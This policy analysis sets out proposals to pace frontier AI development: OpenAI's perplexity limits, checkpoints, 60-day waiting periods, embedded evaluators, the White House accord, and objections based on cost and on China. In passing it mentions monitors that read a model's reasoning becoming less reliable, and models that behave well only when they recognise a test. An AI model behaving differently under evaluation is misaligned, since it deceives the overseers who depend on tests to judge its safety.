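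Assessors could not tell from a company's record whether it was obeying the cap. A company running twice the permitted risk would still have a 78% chance of getting through a year without a catastrophe (0.98^12), compared with 89% for one exactly at the cap. Assessors would have to rely on judgement, and their risk estimates might reasonably differ severalfold, which could decide whether a company had to stop.

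### Limiting how far AI surpasses people

On 30 November 2026, the day Amodei published his second essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. It argues that people could be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if they could not understand it. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold.

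OpenAI wants to set the thresholds using perplexity alongside other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained the idea a week earlier in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He reports the logarithm of perplexity, or log-perplexity, where lower numbers mean better predictions. The last column below converts it into the probability the model typically gives to the correct next piece of text, assuming the usual natural logarithms.

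| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct piece |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began solving open mathematical problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further major abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Pachocki stresses that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at each score. He proposes that companies agree not to cross a common limit until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring AI, such as finding a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning and are becoming less reliable. He wants this soon because AI could greatly speed up pretraining research as early as 2027, probably faster than it speeds up safety work.

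Perplexity has advantages as a measure because a company can track it during pretraining, before the model can act as an agent, and because it does not depend on whether the model behaves well when it recognises a test. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and noted that perplexity helps researchers forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

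Pachocki names four problems himself:

- Companies use different training data and test text, so their scores are hard to compare.
- A perplexity score does not correspond to any particular task.
- Perplexity misses improvements made outside pretraining, such as teaching a model to reason step by step.
- Nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach, because some text is inherently unpredictable.

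The last problem affects where a company should set the limit. A move from 0.8 to 0.7 would remove a third of the avoidable error if the lowest possible score were 0.5, but two thirds if it were 0.65. Pachocki expects equal improvements in score to represent larger gains in intelligence as models approach this minimum, so small steps may become increasingly dangerous.

The most serious weakness of a perplexity limit is that it doesn't cover training done after pretraining. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's perplexity scores changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Progress in that period came almost entirely from reinforcement learning and the shift to reasoning models, so a perplexity limit would hardly have slowed it.

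Comparisons between companies are easier to fix. Companies split text into pieces called tokens in different ways, which affects the average error per token. Suppose one company splits a passage into 250 tokens with an average error of 0.8, and another splits it into 200 tokens with an average error of 1.0. The total error is 200 in both cases, so the models predict the passage equally well despite their different scores. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, has suggested dividing the total by the length of the original text, which would make the scores comparable. Microsoft scored one of its models on OpenAI's test data, using the same way of splitting text, and got 0.819.

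A company could still lower its score by training on text that resembles the test, so an independent body would need to keep the test text secret and replace it regularly. OpenAI measures perplexity on its own internal code, and Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that outsiders can't verify those figures. It adds that OpenAI's proposal relies on agreement between companies, gives governments no specific role, and doesn't specify who would check the limit or what would happen to a company that broke it.

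PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date. OpenAI also has not said what score would correspond to human ability. Without that score, perplexity can show that one model is better than another, but not how far either surpasses people.

### One model under three rules

Suppose a company finishes training a model whose log-perplexity is 0.75, the same as its predecessor's. Reinforcement learning has made the new model much better at hacking and AI research. One country does not allow log-perplexity below 0.70, another has a checkpoint for hacking ability, and a third requires a 60-day waiting period. The second country's regulator takes 20 days to accept the company's evidence of safety.

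| Rule | When the company can sell the model | When it can use the model for capability research |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity limit | At once | At once |
| Checkpoint | Day 20 | Day 20 |
| Waiting period | At once | Day 60 |

The perplexity limit doesn't slow the company, because the model improved after pretraining. Under the waiting period, customers can use the model to attack other people's computers from the first day, but the company can't use it to build a successor for two months. The checkpoint delays both uses until the regulator accepts the evidence.

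Suppose the model has a fault that appears on average once every 45 days while safety staff are studying it. They have a 36% chance of seeing the fault by day 20 and a 74% chance by day 60. The waiting period therefore gives them a better chance of finding a fault that the regulator's tests missed. But if the tests reveal a serious fault, the checkpoint keeps the model out of use until the company fixes it, while the waiting period ends on day 60 unless an agency extends it.

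A different model could reverse the order. If a company planned a larger pretraining run that would take log-perplexity to 0.69, only the perplexity limit would stop the run before the model was finished. Checkpoints are better suited to addressing misuse, and waiting periods are better suited to addressing recursive self-improvement, so a country could reasonably use both.

### Who checks that companies comply

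Embedded evaluators could check whether a company follows most of these rules, since they would work inside it long enough to see how it operates day to day. According to NDTV Profit, Amodei's plan would give them access to offices, systems and internal risk assessments. They could publish their findings independently, with limited restrictions for confidentiality and security. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors, who sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff.

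To check compliance with a waiting period, evaluators could inspect records of which model each research project used. If a company secretly used a new model for 2% of its projects, a random sample of 100 projects would have an 87% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.98^100). This works only if the records are complete. Evaluators would also have to judge whether a project described as safety research was really meant to improve capabilities.

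Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and in October it agreed to have METR assess its models and safety practices. But evaluators with access may not be able to publish everything they write. Anthropic, for example, redacted parts of METR's first assessment. An evaluator who depends on a company for access may also hesitate to criticise it. Bank supervisors have legal authority, and Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier company to admit evaluators.

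The White House Accord on Super Intelligence does not go that far. President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed it on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Amodei says the accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators.

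The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court. None of its measures limits how fast a company trains a model or how soon it uses the model. A company can pass an audit of its own controls even if they allow it to use a new model for research on the first day. The accord could still help with pacing later, because a speed limit needs someone inside each company whose job is to check compliance. Altman sees a discussion of perplexity as a way to advance the accord's aims.

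### Too weak or too costly

The critics who find these limits too weak disagree with Amodei mainly about how long it will take to make AI safe. Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, and thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate an international deal. If China still seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing to China.

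Häggström wants companies to stop whether or not their rivals do. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Amodei's offer amounts to slowing down to 85. The comparison is persuasive if the danger is close and only one company is heading toward it. Amodei would answer that other companies are heading toward it too, and that a company moving more slowly can learn where the danger lies. But that only justifies a delay long enough to learn something, and it is hard to claim that 14 days is enough.

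Other critics think the rules would protect the companies that proposed them. Tech Trenches argues that a company that has just raised $81 billion can easily afford government tests, an embedded evaluator and a long wait, while a smaller company trying to reach the frontier has to pay for the same things with far less money. This is a fair objection to fixed costs such as audits. If these came to $50 million a year, they would take up 0.1% of a $50 billion budget but 5% of a $1 billion budget.

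The objection is weaker for a waiting period that applies only to models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's does, because the leading company would have to wait while those behind it caught up. Some critics suspect that Anthropic wants its rivals to wait because it has fallen behind. A government could reduce the advantage to large companies by paying for audits itself and applying the rules only above a capability threshold.

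The strongest practical objection, raised by Freedom Bunker, is that Amodei's law would bind only American companies, while Chinese companies published the weights of new flagship models nearly every month in 2026. Freedom Bunker reports that one of these models, Kimi K3.1 Pro, ranks only 0.6 points behind GPT-6 Astra on one index. A single index is a poor measure of the American lead, but this result suggests the lead could be small.

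Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and the AI Futures Project puts the leading country's lead at 4 to 8 months. The project forecasts that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the most capable AI by 3.5 to 5 months. That could use up the whole lead if it is only about 4 months, which Amodei's upper limit doesn't rule out. But China might also slow down if it relies partly on copying American progress, and the project estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up even if the leading companies stopped completely.

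Amodei wants to protect the United States' lead over China by tightening export controls on chips and chip-making equipment, and by acting against smuggling and the theft of model weights. Mowshowitz agrees that the United States can take reasonable precautions without losing its lead. These measures might allow a delay of several months, but the delay of many years that Lifland thinks necessary would require China's agreement.

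According to NDTV Profit, Amodei describes four levels of international agreement. Countries could start by banning the most dangerous uses, such as developing biological weapons, then require safety tests before release. They could later limit AI's ability to improve itself, and eventually restrict the overall pace of development. He thinks the earlier steps are more achievable than a global slowdown, because a country that secretly broke a speed limit could gain a decisive advantage. The United States and China have so far agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, which would not limit how fast either develops AI.
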